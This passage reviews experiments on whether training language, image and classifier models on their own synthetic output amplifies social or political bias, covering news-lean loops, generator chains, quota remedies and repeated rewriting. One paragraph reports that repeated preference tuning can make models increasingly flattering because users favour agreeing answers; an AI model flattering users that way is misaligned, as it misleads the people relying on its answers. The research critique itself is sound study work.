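In the recursive few-shot version, the gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.45, close to where it began. The fall was not a recovery, because a model that guesses at random also has no gap, being equally unreliable for everyone. The model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.6, about the level of random guessing among four options, and its accuracy on the occupation test had dropped from 80% to 72%.

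The versions that returned to the same starting model come closest to showing fairness collapse as Proskurina and colleagues define it. Their gap scores ended at 17.9 (seeded) and 18.9 (few-shot), while their MMLU scores fell by only 3 to 5 points. But nearly all of the seeded version's rise came in the first round, and its gap score then swung between 14.2 and 18.3. The study gives no error margins, so with swings of that size, a change of two or three points is hard to interpret. The other bias tests did not agree. In the recursive seeded version, one measure of gender stereotypes doubled, while the share of stereotyped sentences the model preferred on another, CrowS-Pairs, ended slightly below its starting level.

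### News with simulated users

In the first two experiments, nobody reacts to what the model writes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied GPT-2, added such reactions, known as performative feedback, in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They used the same collection of news articles, but only those from left- and right-leaning outlets. The model read 256 tokens and wrote the next 256, and a classifier labelled the result as left or right, so an even-handed model would score 50%.

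The experiment simulated users with a preset schedule of prompts, which did not depend on how well the model served anyone. Left-leaning articles fell from 40% of the prompts to 22% by the third round, as if left-leaning readers were gradually giving up on the system. (One passage in the paper gives the left the larger initial share, but its other figures imply 40%.)

In Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share rose from 55.9% to 71.4% over three rounds of training on continuations the model had generated. When Wang, Cai and colleagues kept the same training schedule but used the original human-written continuations, the share reached 59.8%. That rise of about 4 points includes the effect of the changing mix of prompts. The other 12 points or so came from replacing human text with the model's own.

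The simulated departure of left-leaning readers added less than the paper's emphasis on feedback suggests. Llama 2 7B, an older model, went from 58% to 70.6% with no feedback and the same prompts in every round. It reached 74.0% when the readers departed, and 74.6% when it received new prompts each round and the mix of left and right stayed fixed. In this comparison, losing the left-leaning readers had no visible effect beyond that of using new prompts.

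A second task, which tested whether models prefer factual to creative answers, showed a similar rise in bias. The effect looks larger than it was because the researchers stretched the raw scores, which all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, over the full scale.

Gaps between groups shrank in a third task, which used different models. It compared accuracy on easy problems from Chinese school exams with accuracy on hard ones from mathematics olympiads. As the Qwen2.5-Math models trained on their own solutions, the gap narrowed, but overall accuracy also fell. Suppose accuracy drops from 80% to 50% on easy problems and from 30% to 20% on hard ones. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 30, although the model has become worse at both. An accuracy gap can't be larger than the higher of the two accuracies, but a slant in a model's writing has no such limit and can keep growing while the writing deteriorates.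 The two results are therefore compatible, and the narrower accuracy gap is not evidence that synthetic data make a system fairer. It resembles the result for the few-shot biographies, where the gap closed because the model was failing.

As a remedy, Wang, Cai and colleagues proposed reward-based reweighting. The model writes at least four continuations for each prompt, and a formula scores them on fluency and on whether they are close enough in meaning to the real continuation, with the second weighted three times as heavily. The highest-scoring continuations go into the training set. The method also generates more continuations for the shrinking group's prompts and keeps more of them, which offsets the loss of users. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on the news task, it limited the bias more than accumulation and three simpler filters did. On the task with factual and creative answers, accumulation worked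 better.

The remedy compares each candidate with the human continuation of the same article, so a developer must already have the text that the synthetic data are meant to replace. Training on that text directly would be simpler, and in the Llama runs it kept the lean far smaller. The method would be more useful if it didn't need the human text, but then a badly chosen scoring rule could introduce its own bias, as the paper acknowledges.

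### What makes the bias compound

The table shows the main runs next to their human-text controls, where these exist. The gap scores are from after four rounds, to match the control.

| Run | Measure | Start of loop | After rounds on model text | After the same rounds on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Right-leaning share | 53.7% | 67.6% (round 6) | No such run |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, recursive seeded | Gap score | 13.2 | 20.4 | 12.6 |
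| Qwen2.5-0.5B, recursive few-shot | Gap score | 13.2 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continuing from the latest model | Right-leaning share | 55.9% | 71.4% (round 3) | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, restarting from the base model | Right-leaning share | 55.9% | 64.9% (round 3) | 60.9% |

The two Llama runs suggest that the right-leaning share grows more when each round continues training the latest model than when it restarts from the base model. The share rose by 7.4, 4.9 and 3.2 points in successive rounds of continued training, and by 6.3, 2.6 and 0.1 points with restarts. With restarts, only the generated text carries over between rounds, while continued training also keeps earlier changes to the model's parameters. The rises with restarts look much more like a one-time shift than compound growth, though three rounds are too few to be sure.

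Keeping human data in the mix usually helped, but not always. Accumulation brought GPT-2's lean below its starting level, but Wang, Cai and colleagues found that it only slowed the rise on the news task and did not help in Llama 2 7B with continued training. One plausible reason is that GPT-2's original articles were evenly balanced, while 60% of those in the later study were right-leaning, so keeping them would mean still training the model on a skewed mix.

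Adding text from another model did not reliably limit the bias. When half the training text came from Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share in Qwen2.5-1.5B still rose from 62% to 72% with continued training. When only a fifth of the text came from Qwen itself, the share rose from 60% to 70% in the first round and then fell to 67%. The bias seems to have stopped compounding in that case, but the initial shift remained.

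The agreement between the two news studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used the same collection of articles and the same kind of classifier, which learned to recognise the prose of particular outlets. If such a classifier tends to label clumsy text as right-leaning, a loss of quality would appear as a political shift in both studies. The Llama figures partly reduce this concern. The quality score fell mainly in the first round, from 2.54 to 2.28 out of 3, and then barely changed, while the right-leaning share kept rising from 63% to 71%. Low-temperature sampling cannot explain the rise either, because Wang, Cai and colleagues generated the training text at a temperature of 1. Human readers have not yet checked whether the later articles are more right-wing.

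### Larger models and other traits

The largest test so far, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), found much less amplification in models of up to 70 billion parameters. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers used a small set of examples to give a model one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. In most runs, each later round trained a fresh copy of the original model on text from the previous round's model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplifying if the rating had risen by at least 15 points in the fourth round or later.

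Only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents met this standard. In chat-style training, larger samples made a trait more stable but not stronger, and some traits persisted for 20 rounds without growing. When a trait did grow, the text usually became incoherent. For example, one model with a superstitious trait ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

Amplification was also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated the amplifying chat-style runs with the same trait-bearing model but new random draws, and 43 of 170 repeats amplified again, which means that chance had a large part in the original results. When they retrained the trait-bearing model as well, only 1 of 170 repeats amplified. This second result is less informative because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait properly, so they had little to amplify. The GPT-2 and biography studies do not report repeats of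 this kind.

The results from Roe's group are good evidence against frequent runaway growth, but weaker evidence against a slow drift of a few points per round like those the earlier experiments might show. The 15-point threshold is demanding. GPT-2's right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points during its loop, and the rise in Llama 3.1 8B happened within three rounds, so neither would have counted on a comparable scale. Roe's group also studied traits that they had just implanted, often with a few dozen examples, while gender stereotypes and political leanings come from all of a model's training.

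The drift is not always to the right. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on tweets by US senators for 20 generations, with five repeats and fresh human tweets each time. They varied the share of left-wing tweets in the human data from none to all. Strong leanings in either direction weakened, a moderate lean to the left grew, and a moderate lean to the right reversed. A pull towards a single point slightly left of centre would produce all three patterns. The same loop can therefore appear to amplify a bias or correct it, depending on the political lean of the human data.

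Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) saw something similar without retraining in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They fed a small model's instructions back to it for three generations. On one measure of gender bias, the level rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in a run that started low and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 in one that started high. They conclude that the model has a natural level of about 0.11 to 0.13, though the high run ended well above this. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 in the low run and barely changed in the high one.

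These loops are all far smaller than the training of a leading commercial model, which uses much more text from many sources, followed by several stages of tuning. The experiments used at most a few thousand or tens of thousands of texts per round, often of a single kind. It is therefore unknown whether the shift per round shrinks when synthetic text is a small part of a broad mixture, or whether later tuning would hide, undo or add to it. The few comparisons of model size do not show what would happen at that scale. Roe and colleagues saw similar trends for two traits in Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. On the mathematics task of Wang, Cai and colleagues, simulated feedback slowed the decline in performance of a model with 1.5 billion parameters but sped it up in one with 7 billion.

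Preference tuning may deserve particular attention, because companies keep updating deployed models on new judgements of their answers. Roe and colleagues simulated this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. They always took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each round started from the previous round's model, superstition and a mystical, effusive tone grew reliably, often while the answers stayed coherent. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful financial advice hardly increased. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

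That set-up rewards the trait almost by design, since the preferred answers show more of it than the rejected ones. In a small DPO trial on news, Wang, Cai and colleagues instead picked the preferred continuations by text quality alone. With continued training and the same schedule of departing readers, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% over three rounds, and writing quality improved. Whether repeated preference tuning amplifies a bias seems to depend on whether the judgements favour it, even slightly. Roe and colleagues consider flattery a likely case of such amplification, because users may keep preferring answers that agree with them.

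## Experiments with images and classifiers, where results disagree

Image models are often small enough for researchers to train from scratch in every round, and a classifier can then count how often each group appears in thousands of pictures. The results conflict more openly than those from text experiments. In one experiment, a group that made up 42% of the real photographs vanished from the output. In another, the gap between men and women narrowed on one measure as synthetic images replaced real ones.

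### Chains of classifiers and generators

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, ran two kinds of chain. In the classifier chain, a generator trained once on real images supplies all the images. A labelling model, also trained on real data, labels them for the first classifier, and each later classifier learns from its predecessor's labels. Only errors in the labels carry over. In the generator chain, each generator also trains on the previous generator's images, so errors in the images carry over too.

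The experiments used four collections of images. Two contained digits, one handwritten and one from photographs of house numbers, which the researchers coloured red or green to create artificial groups. The classifier had to decide whether each digit was below five. One of the two answers counted as favourable, and 70% of the digits with that answer were green. The third collection was CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the classifier predicted whether annotators had called each person attractive. The fourth was FairFace, a set of faces roughly balanced by race and gender, and the classifier predicted each person's gender.

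Over 40 rounds of the classifier chain, accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15%. On the house numbers, the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps each grew by about 20 points. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten rounds, and the equalized odds gap also grew by about 20 points.

The FairFace result overstates the harm done by the loop. The labelling model trained on real photographs was right 88% of the time, 38 points above chance. About 31 of those points were lost before any classifier learned from another, because the generator's pictures were poor. On CelebA, the first classifier was already close to chance because the generator had distorted the balance between attractive and unattractive faces. The digit runs are better evidence of gradual decline because they began with classifiers that worked.

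The generator chain failed faster. Its images became useless for training a classifier after about 15 rounds for handwritten digits, 5 for house numbers and between 1 and 5 for faces. Men, the minority group in CelebA, made up 42% of the real photographs, but their share of the generated faces eventually fell to 0%. Wyllie and colleagues chose which group and which answer to call favoured partly by looking at where the generators ended up, so the result does not mean that such loops always work against a disadvantaged group.

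The direction of the drift was hard to predict. The handwriting generator converged on a shape like an 8, which happened to belong to the favourable class, so that class took over while the balance of red and green barely changed. The house numbers came to resemble a 3. The faces converged on women whom the labelling model called unattractive, although slightly more than half of the real faces were labelled attractive. FairFace images deteriorated badly but kept their balance of groups and classes. Varying the initial balance of the handwritten digits hardly changed the outcome. The way the generator failed seems to have mattered more than the skew in the original data, so these runs are better evidence of model collapse with unequal effects than of an existing bias reinforcing itself.

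Wyllie and colleagues also tested the effect of the labels by running generator chains in which the original labelling model labelled every round. The resulting classifiers were 10 to 20 points less accurate than the chained ones, because the pictures no longer resembled the labelling model's training data. But they also looked much fairer, because they eventually gave every digit the favourable answer. The chained classifiers adapted to the changing pictures and eventually gave the favourable answer only to green digits. They looked accurate and fair when the researchers compared them with their immediate predecessors instead of with real data.

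Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably in both kinds of chain. But accuracy on the handwritten digits fell even when all the generators' training images were real, because the classifiers were still trained on labels from earlier classifiers.

### Filling quotas to counter the drift

Wyllie and colleagues tested a method called STAR to counteract the loss of groups. The name refers to algorithmic reparation, the idea that models should compensate groups that have suffered discrimination. STAR aims to fill each training batch with an equal number of images for every combination of group and label. It draws somewhat more images than the batch needs, uses models to label them, and selects from them to fill each quota. If a combination runs short, STAR makes up the difference with images drawn at random.

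For the handwritten digits, a batch holds 256 images and STAR draws 320. With the original proportions, those include about 112 favourable green digits, 112 unfavourable red ones and 48 of each other combination. The quota for each combination is 64, so both smaller combinations fall 16 short. If the leftovers fill those places, each smaller combination makes up 19% of the batch instead of 15%. The change is small, but it alters the labels the next classifier receives, so it can build up over rounds as a bias does.

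In the classifier chain, STAR reduced the demographic parity gap on both sets of digits and on CelebA. On the handwritten digits, however, the equalized odds gap began to rise after about 15 rounds while the demographic parity gap kept falling. The two measures conflict because the favourable answer is correct for 70% of green digits and 30% of red ones. A classifier that makes no errors therefore has an equalized odds gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 40 points. A classifier that gives the favourable answer to half of each group has no demographic parity gap, but in every 100 digits of each colour, it must give that answer to 20 of the 70 red digits that should not receive it and withhold it from 20 of the 70 green digits that should. Its equalized odds gap is 29 points.

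The choice of measure depends on whether the original labels can be trusted. Departing from them may be the goal if they record past discrimination, as with a bank's old loan decisions, but it is an error if they record which digit is in a picture. The experiment shows that the measures can conflict, but it cannot show which one to prefer because the colour of a digit does not affect anyone's interests.

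STAR also depends on the generator producing members of every group. On FairFace, the generator made few convincing faces of people who were not white, and the model that assigned race was right only 62% of the time, though it did much better on white faces. The quotas could not correct for these problems, and large gaps between races remained even though the real collection was balanced. When the researchers applied quotas to the generators' training instead, the mix of groups and labels held up better in all four collections. On the house numbers, however, the classifiers were less fair than when the quotas applied only to classifier training. This may be because the method reuses rare images more often, which exposes them to more rounds of copying errors.

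### Choosing the best-looking images

Wyllie's generators produced images without favouring the better ones. In practice, people discard bad pictures, and many image generators have a setting that favours typical, clean-looking results. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) included this preference in three kinds of loop: one used only synthetic data, one added synthetic data to a fixed set of real images, and one received new real images in every round.

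A number λ between 0 and 1 describes the strength of the preference, where 1 means no preference. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, λ multiplies the variance of the samples, as temperature does. If each new model learns only from such samples, the expected variance after n rounds is λⁿ times the original. With λ at 0.7, the expected variance after five rounds is 17% of the original. Even without a preference, sampling noise eventually reduces the variance to zero.

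The main experiments used StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic portraits, and a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step) trained on handwritten digits. They measured quality as the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and variety as the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Both declined in the fully synthetic loop without a preference. A faint cross-hatched pattern, which came from the generator and not from the photographs, also grew more visible in the portraits with each round.

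When Alemohammad and colleagues favoured typical samples, quality improved but variety fell faster. After ten rounds, the digits were still legible, but the model wrote each one almost the same way every time. Checking the images one at a time would not reveal this problem. The study did not count how often different groups of people appeared, so it is only indirect evidence of social bias. Still, a preference for typical faces should first remove the faces least typical of the training data, including those of people who rarely appear in it.

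Keeping the real portraits in the training set, together with synthetic images from all earlier rounds, slowed the decline but did not stop it during the experiment. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that fixed real data only delays the damage. That is a strong claim to base on a few rounds, which cannot show whether the error would keep rising or eventually level off. Gerstgrasser's group proved that the error does level off in linear regression when data accumulates across rounds.

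Adding new real images had a clearer effect. With 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones per round, the error settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was. In simulations with Gaussian distributions, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the result because it passed on information from the real samples that earlier models were trained on. Too much synthetic data made the result worse, and a stronger preference for typical samples lowered the amount that could be used before this happened.

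### Replacing real images in one step

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the images in CC3M, a collection of about 2.8 million captioned images from the web. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, generated each replacement from the original image's caption. The researchers then trained OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, on each version of the collection.

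They then tested how well OpenCLIP served different groups, for instance by how often it ranked the right picture for a caption among the first five. As the share of synthetic images grew, the gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Of twelve comparisons across several measures, the paper counts six as having no clear trend. Its sorting is inconsistent, since it lists the gender gap in finding pictures both as shrinking and as having no trend, but the results don't show a general increase in bias however they are sorted.

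Chen and colleagues also replaced images in COCO, a smaller collection captioned by people, and trained two captioning models on it. To measure bias, they removed gendered words or other direct references to a group from the captions and had a classifier guess the group from the remaining text. The score is higher when the group is easier to guess from the model's captions than from human ones. The table gives this score alongside CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people.

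| Images replaced | ClipCap, skin tone | ClipCap, gender | Transformer, gender | ClipCap, caption quality (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 105.0 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 105.1 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 104.5 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 104.1 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 102.4 |
| All | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 84.6 |

Gender bias in the Transformer model doubled with the 20% mixture but fell by more than a third when everything was replaced, so the conclusion depends on which mixture is tested. The clearest increase, for skin tone in ClipCap, is not very steady either. More than half of it comes in the last step, when caption quality also drops sharply.

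Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the absence of a general trend. The first is that the real collections were already so skewed that synthetic images with a similar skew would change little. In the part of CC3M with demographic labels, for example, 3,166 images showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. The second is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, especially in groups of people, and a model cannot learn much about gender or age from a blurred face. If the second explanation is right, the gender gap narrowed because of poor image quality, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this effect because later generators may not blur faces.

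The experiment replaced real images with synthetic ones only once. Stable Diffusion never trained on its own pictures, so the result cannot show whether bias would compound over repeated rounds of training. Going from 20% to 100% synthetic images increases their share within one round, and the 100% version is not equivalent to a fifth round. The study is good evidence that training once on a large share of synthetic images does not necessarily make a model more biased on every measure.

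### Several rounds with the original images kept

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran several rounds of training. In each round, they trained a new generator on the current dataset, added its filtered output to the dataset, and trained a set of image classifiers on the result. The dataset always included the original images, along with synthetic images from at most the three latest rounds.

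On handwritten digits in three colours, ten rounds generally improved accuracy and barely changed the average gap between colours. Results for the worst-served subgroups depended on the classifier. When the colours were evenly distributed at the start, two large networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, improved on these subgroups, while three smaller ones declined. When the colours were uneven, VGG-19 declined and AlexNet, one of the smaller networks, improved. Starting with uneven colours did not make bias grow faster overall.

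The second dataset, CIFAR-20/100, sorts everyday images into 20 broad classes, each with five subgroups whose labels are not given to the classifier. Here accuracy fell, by up to 20% for the smallest network, while the equal opportunity gap between subgroups narrowed in every network trained from scratch. Networks pretrained on a large photograph collection started out much more accurate but deteriorated faster, and more of them became less fair.

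In the third dataset, Hard ImageNet, objects nearly always appear in the same surroundings, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the background. After four rounds with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, most classifiers had become less accurate, but all of them tended to rely less on the background. The researchers tested this by covering the object, because if accuracy then drops sharply, the classifier must have been using the object.

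Some of these gains are hard to distinguish from damage because, as in the text experiments, an accuracy gap can close when the model gets worse. The synthetic images were also poor, judging by the Fréchet inception distance that Zhang and colleagues report. This metric compares the statistics of real and generated images and is 0 if they match. On CIFAR-20/100 it was 249 in the first round and 223 in the tenth, both very poor scores. On Hard ImageNet it rose from 51 in the second round to 186 in the third.

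They summarise the possible influences in a formula for the bias B in each round:

B(t + 1) = (1 − γ) × (1 + δ_D + δ_Q(1 − q) + δ_U u) × B(t).

Here γ is the classifier's capacity to reduce bias, q is the quality of the images, and u is the generator's tendency to over-produce common cases. The three δ terms are constants for the bias in the dataset and for the strength of the other two effects. Bias grows if the whole factor is above 1. This is the same rule as in Bohdal's toy model, except that the formula breaks the amplification rate into parts. Zhang and colleagues call the formula a conjecture and did not estimate its constants, so it cannot yet predict whether bias will grow or shrink in a new loop. It also fits their own results imperfectly. They suppose that larger networks have a higher γ, but VGG-19 changed from improving to declining when only the distribution of colours changed.

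### When prompts differ from training captions

The disagreement begins even before any retraining, with the question of how much bias an image generator adds to what it learned. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion because its training images and captions were public. For 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in the training images (T) with the share in images from short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" (G). They defined amplification as

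|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

which measures how much further the output is from an even split. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification was 15 points. The average over all occupations and four prompts was 12.6 points.

Much of this amplification came from an unequal comparison. About 60% of the training captions mentioned gender, and they did so more often when it was unexpected. For example, captions specified gender for 68% of the female mechanics but 30% of the male ones. The prompts never mentioned gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that didn't mention it either. Among the training images of engineers with such captions, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images, so there was no amplification for engineers.

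Across all occupations, leaving out captions that mentioned gender lowered average amplification to 8.7 points. Further limiting the comparison to captions that resembled the prompts lowered it to 4.4. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, it was 0.7. They treat this figure as a lower bound because many of the captions specified a gender. For captions that did not, amplification was only about 2 points.

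The finding corrects the explanation, but much of the problem remains. People who make pictures usually write short prompts, and if they post the results online, a later training set will contain more male engineers whatever the cause. The engineer figures suggest that adding many pictures from prompts that don't mention gender would pull the share of women in the pool from 25% towards 10%. But the share among images whose captions don't mention gender would still be 10%, so the next model should keep producing about 10% women from a short prompt. On these figures, the pool would shift once and then stop, unless something else, such as a preference for typical samples, pushed it further in each round.

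The same finding helps explain the mixed results of Chen and colleagues. They used the original captions as prompts, which is close to the condition in which Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification. Even when all the pictures were synthetic, much of what appeared in each one still depended on human-written text. A web full of pictures generated from short prompts could be considerably more skewed.

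A more recent experiment removed that human guidance and involved no retraining. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, had one model describe a photograph in at most 60 words, focusing on the person's activity or emotion, and another draw a new picture from the description. The descriptions rarely mentioned gender or age, so the image model had to supply both. The people in the new pictures tended to look younger than those in the originals, and, mainly in pictures of emotions, more of them looked female. In trials with repeated passes, successive pictures and descriptions soon became very similar, so the main experiment used a single pass. This similarity suggests that the pictures quickly shifted to the image model's own defaults, though the mix of people may still have been changing. The vision-language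 model LLaVA judged age and gender in the generated pictures, so any systematic errors it made could look like a shift in who appears.

### Why the results disagree

The studies that reused images as training data differ in several respects at once.

| Experiment | Rounds | Human material after the first round | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyllie and colleagues, classifier chain | Up to 40 | None in the main runs, half in others | Accuracy fell and gaps usually widened |
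| Wyllie and colleagues, generator chain | Up to 40 | None in the main runs, half in others | Groups or classes often disappeared, in unpredictable directions |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Several, depending on the run | None, fixed images or new images | Variety fell unless enough new images arrived |
| Chen and colleagues | One substitution | All captions, and from none to 80% of images | Bias rose, fell or fluctuated by measure |
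| Zhang and colleagues | 4 or 10 | All original images | Results varied by dataset, classifier and measure |

The number of rounds only partly explains why the results disagree. A single substitution cannot test whether bias compounds, but bias did not grow steadily over ten rounds in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In Wyllie's face experiments, much of the damage occurred within the first few rounds.

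The amount of human material better explains why the results disagree. The CelebA run in which men disappeared from the generated images used no real images after the first round. Human labels also matter. Taori and Hashimoto's classifier of small images barely drifted over 90 rounds when people supplied a fifth of the new labels, while Wyllie's classifier chains, with no new human labels, lost much of their accuracy in fewer than 45 rounds. Other differences between these experiments, including the quality of the generated images, may explain part of the contrast. Captions are also human material, and their influence is missed if only synthetic images are counted.

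Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Wyllie and colleagues counted who appeared in the generated pictures, while Zhang and colleagues mostly compared how accurate classifiers were for different subgroups. A loop could remove most pictures of a group while a classifier trained on the remaining pictures seemed to become fairer. The two results would be compatible, but only counting the pictures would show that the group was disappearing.

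Poor image quality can increase or reduce the bias an experiment finds. In Wyllie's experiments, small generators called variational autoencoders, which tend to produce blurry pictures, lost whole groups as they failed. In Chen's, blurred faces may have hidden the traits on which a bias could form. Better generators could reduce both effects, but sharper pictures are not necessarily more balanced. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations from four versions of Stable Diffusion and finds a stronger gender skew in SDXL than in either the older version 1.5 or the newer version 3 Medium. On average, the models showed women 20 to 46 percentage points less often than US labour statistics would suggest. The paper compares separate releases rather than rounds of a loop, but its findings mean that results from version 1.5, which both Chen's and Zhang's groups used,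 may not apply to later versions.

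## Experiments on repeated rewriting and on people who use AI output

Bias can also build up without any change to the model. For example, a website might use AI to summarise another website's AI-generated summary, or a reader might learn what a typical manager looks like from AI-generated pictures. Researchers study the first case with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own last output without seeing earlier versions. They study the second by showing people AI output and measuring whether it changes their judgements.

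When the model and its instructions stay the same, repeated rewriting can shift content towards a fixed end point, whereas retraining can move that end point in every round. Suppose a model repeatedly rewrites biographies of carpenters, and each rewrite turns a woman into a man 2% of the time and a man into a woman 0.5% of the time. If half the carpenters are women at the start, their share falls by less than a percentage point in the first rewrite, but to 43% after ten and 28% after fifty. It then levels off at 20%, where the changes in the two directions cancel out. If only 5% were women at the start, their share would rise towards the same 20%.

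### Tone, length and wording

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for such end points in six language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They used 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. The models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Each chain ran for 50 steps, and software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

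In one of the starting texts, a Vietnam veteran angrily ends his friendship with someone who had mocked his combat record. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, he still ends the friendship, but in the measured tone of a formal complaint. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, the text is a general appeal for empathy and authentic relationships. After 50 continuations, it is a tribute to a beloved friend who has died.

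To locate the end points, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores before and after each set of chains:

final score = I + s × initial score.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the score toward I/(1 − s), called an attractor, and 1 − s measures the strength of the pull. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.5, a text with a positivity of −0.6 would score 0 after 50 steps and 0.3 after 100, and would continue toward 0.6.

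Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but the test is easy to pass. On a scale with a minimum and a maximum, even random changes flatten the line, because a text at the maximum can only move down. A single line can also represent only one end point, but the Llama 3 chains tended to split into a positive group and a negative one.

Toxicity fell to nearly zero within a few steps, while positivity changed little under rephrasing. The pull was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing, and it generally grew when the researchers asked one model for "radical" instead of "very minor" changes. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Testing only one step could also lead someone to choose the wrong model. When the models wrote from inspiration, Mistral-7B was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model after the first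 step but much more toxic after nine.

An attractor in this sense is an average score, and the text itself may keep changing. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times to check for exact repetition. When the models always chose the most likely token, most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B, given the same starting sentence, ended up alternating between a version in which a story "commences" and one in which a narrative "begins", and did not return to the original.

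With random sampling, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer, although some old ones came back. Sentences also recurred when two different models took turns. Individual sentences within paragraphs repeated word for word, but whole paragraphs rarely did. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites similar convergence in code that a model repeatedly revises.

### Accuracy and certainty

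A text's meaning can drift a long way while every version reads well. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral-7B. The table shows how one news item changed as Llama repeatedly translated it into Thai and back.

| Round trips | Who | Money | Accident |
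|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver | A fine; the car was worth £50,000 | A load of slabs falls off on a bend and wrecks a passing car |
| 2 | A lorry driver | A fine; the car was worth up to £50,000 | One stone slab falls off and damages a passing car |
| 10 | A bus | A fine of $50,000 | A large rock comes off the bus and forces cars to swerve |
| 50 | A bus | Compensation of $50,000 | A rock hits the bus as it changes lanes, causing an explosion |
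| 100 | A small car | Compensation of $50,000 | A rock hits the car, causing an explosion |

The figure of 50,000 stays in the text to the end, but it changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. The driver is gone from the text by the tenth round trip. The model receives only the latest version, so later steps can restore these details only by chance.

To measure the loss, Mohamed and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each translation into small claims and check them against the original. On the news articles, Llama's accuracy fell more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. When each round passed through four languages in random order, with both Llama and Mistral translating, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred, so nearly all of the loss occurred in the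 first ten. Repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts, and the loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 steps.

Accuracy depended heavily on the settings. With French and a temperature close to zero, it dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Stricter instructions also preserved more facts. All the translating models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so these rates of loss may not apply to much larger ones.

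Newer models still change how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports five times in a row. In one radiology example, Qwen3 8B turned a possible explanation for a finding into a definite one. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain than the originals after one paraphrase, and 40% after five.

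The shift does accumulate, but more slowly than repeated independent errors would produce. If every paraphrase had a 20% chance of removing the caution from a sentence and nothing restored it, 67% of the sentences would have lost it after five steps. Some sentences must be less likely to change than others, or later paraphrases must sometimes restore the caution. With the scientific sentences, most of the shift happened in the first step and later steps added little.

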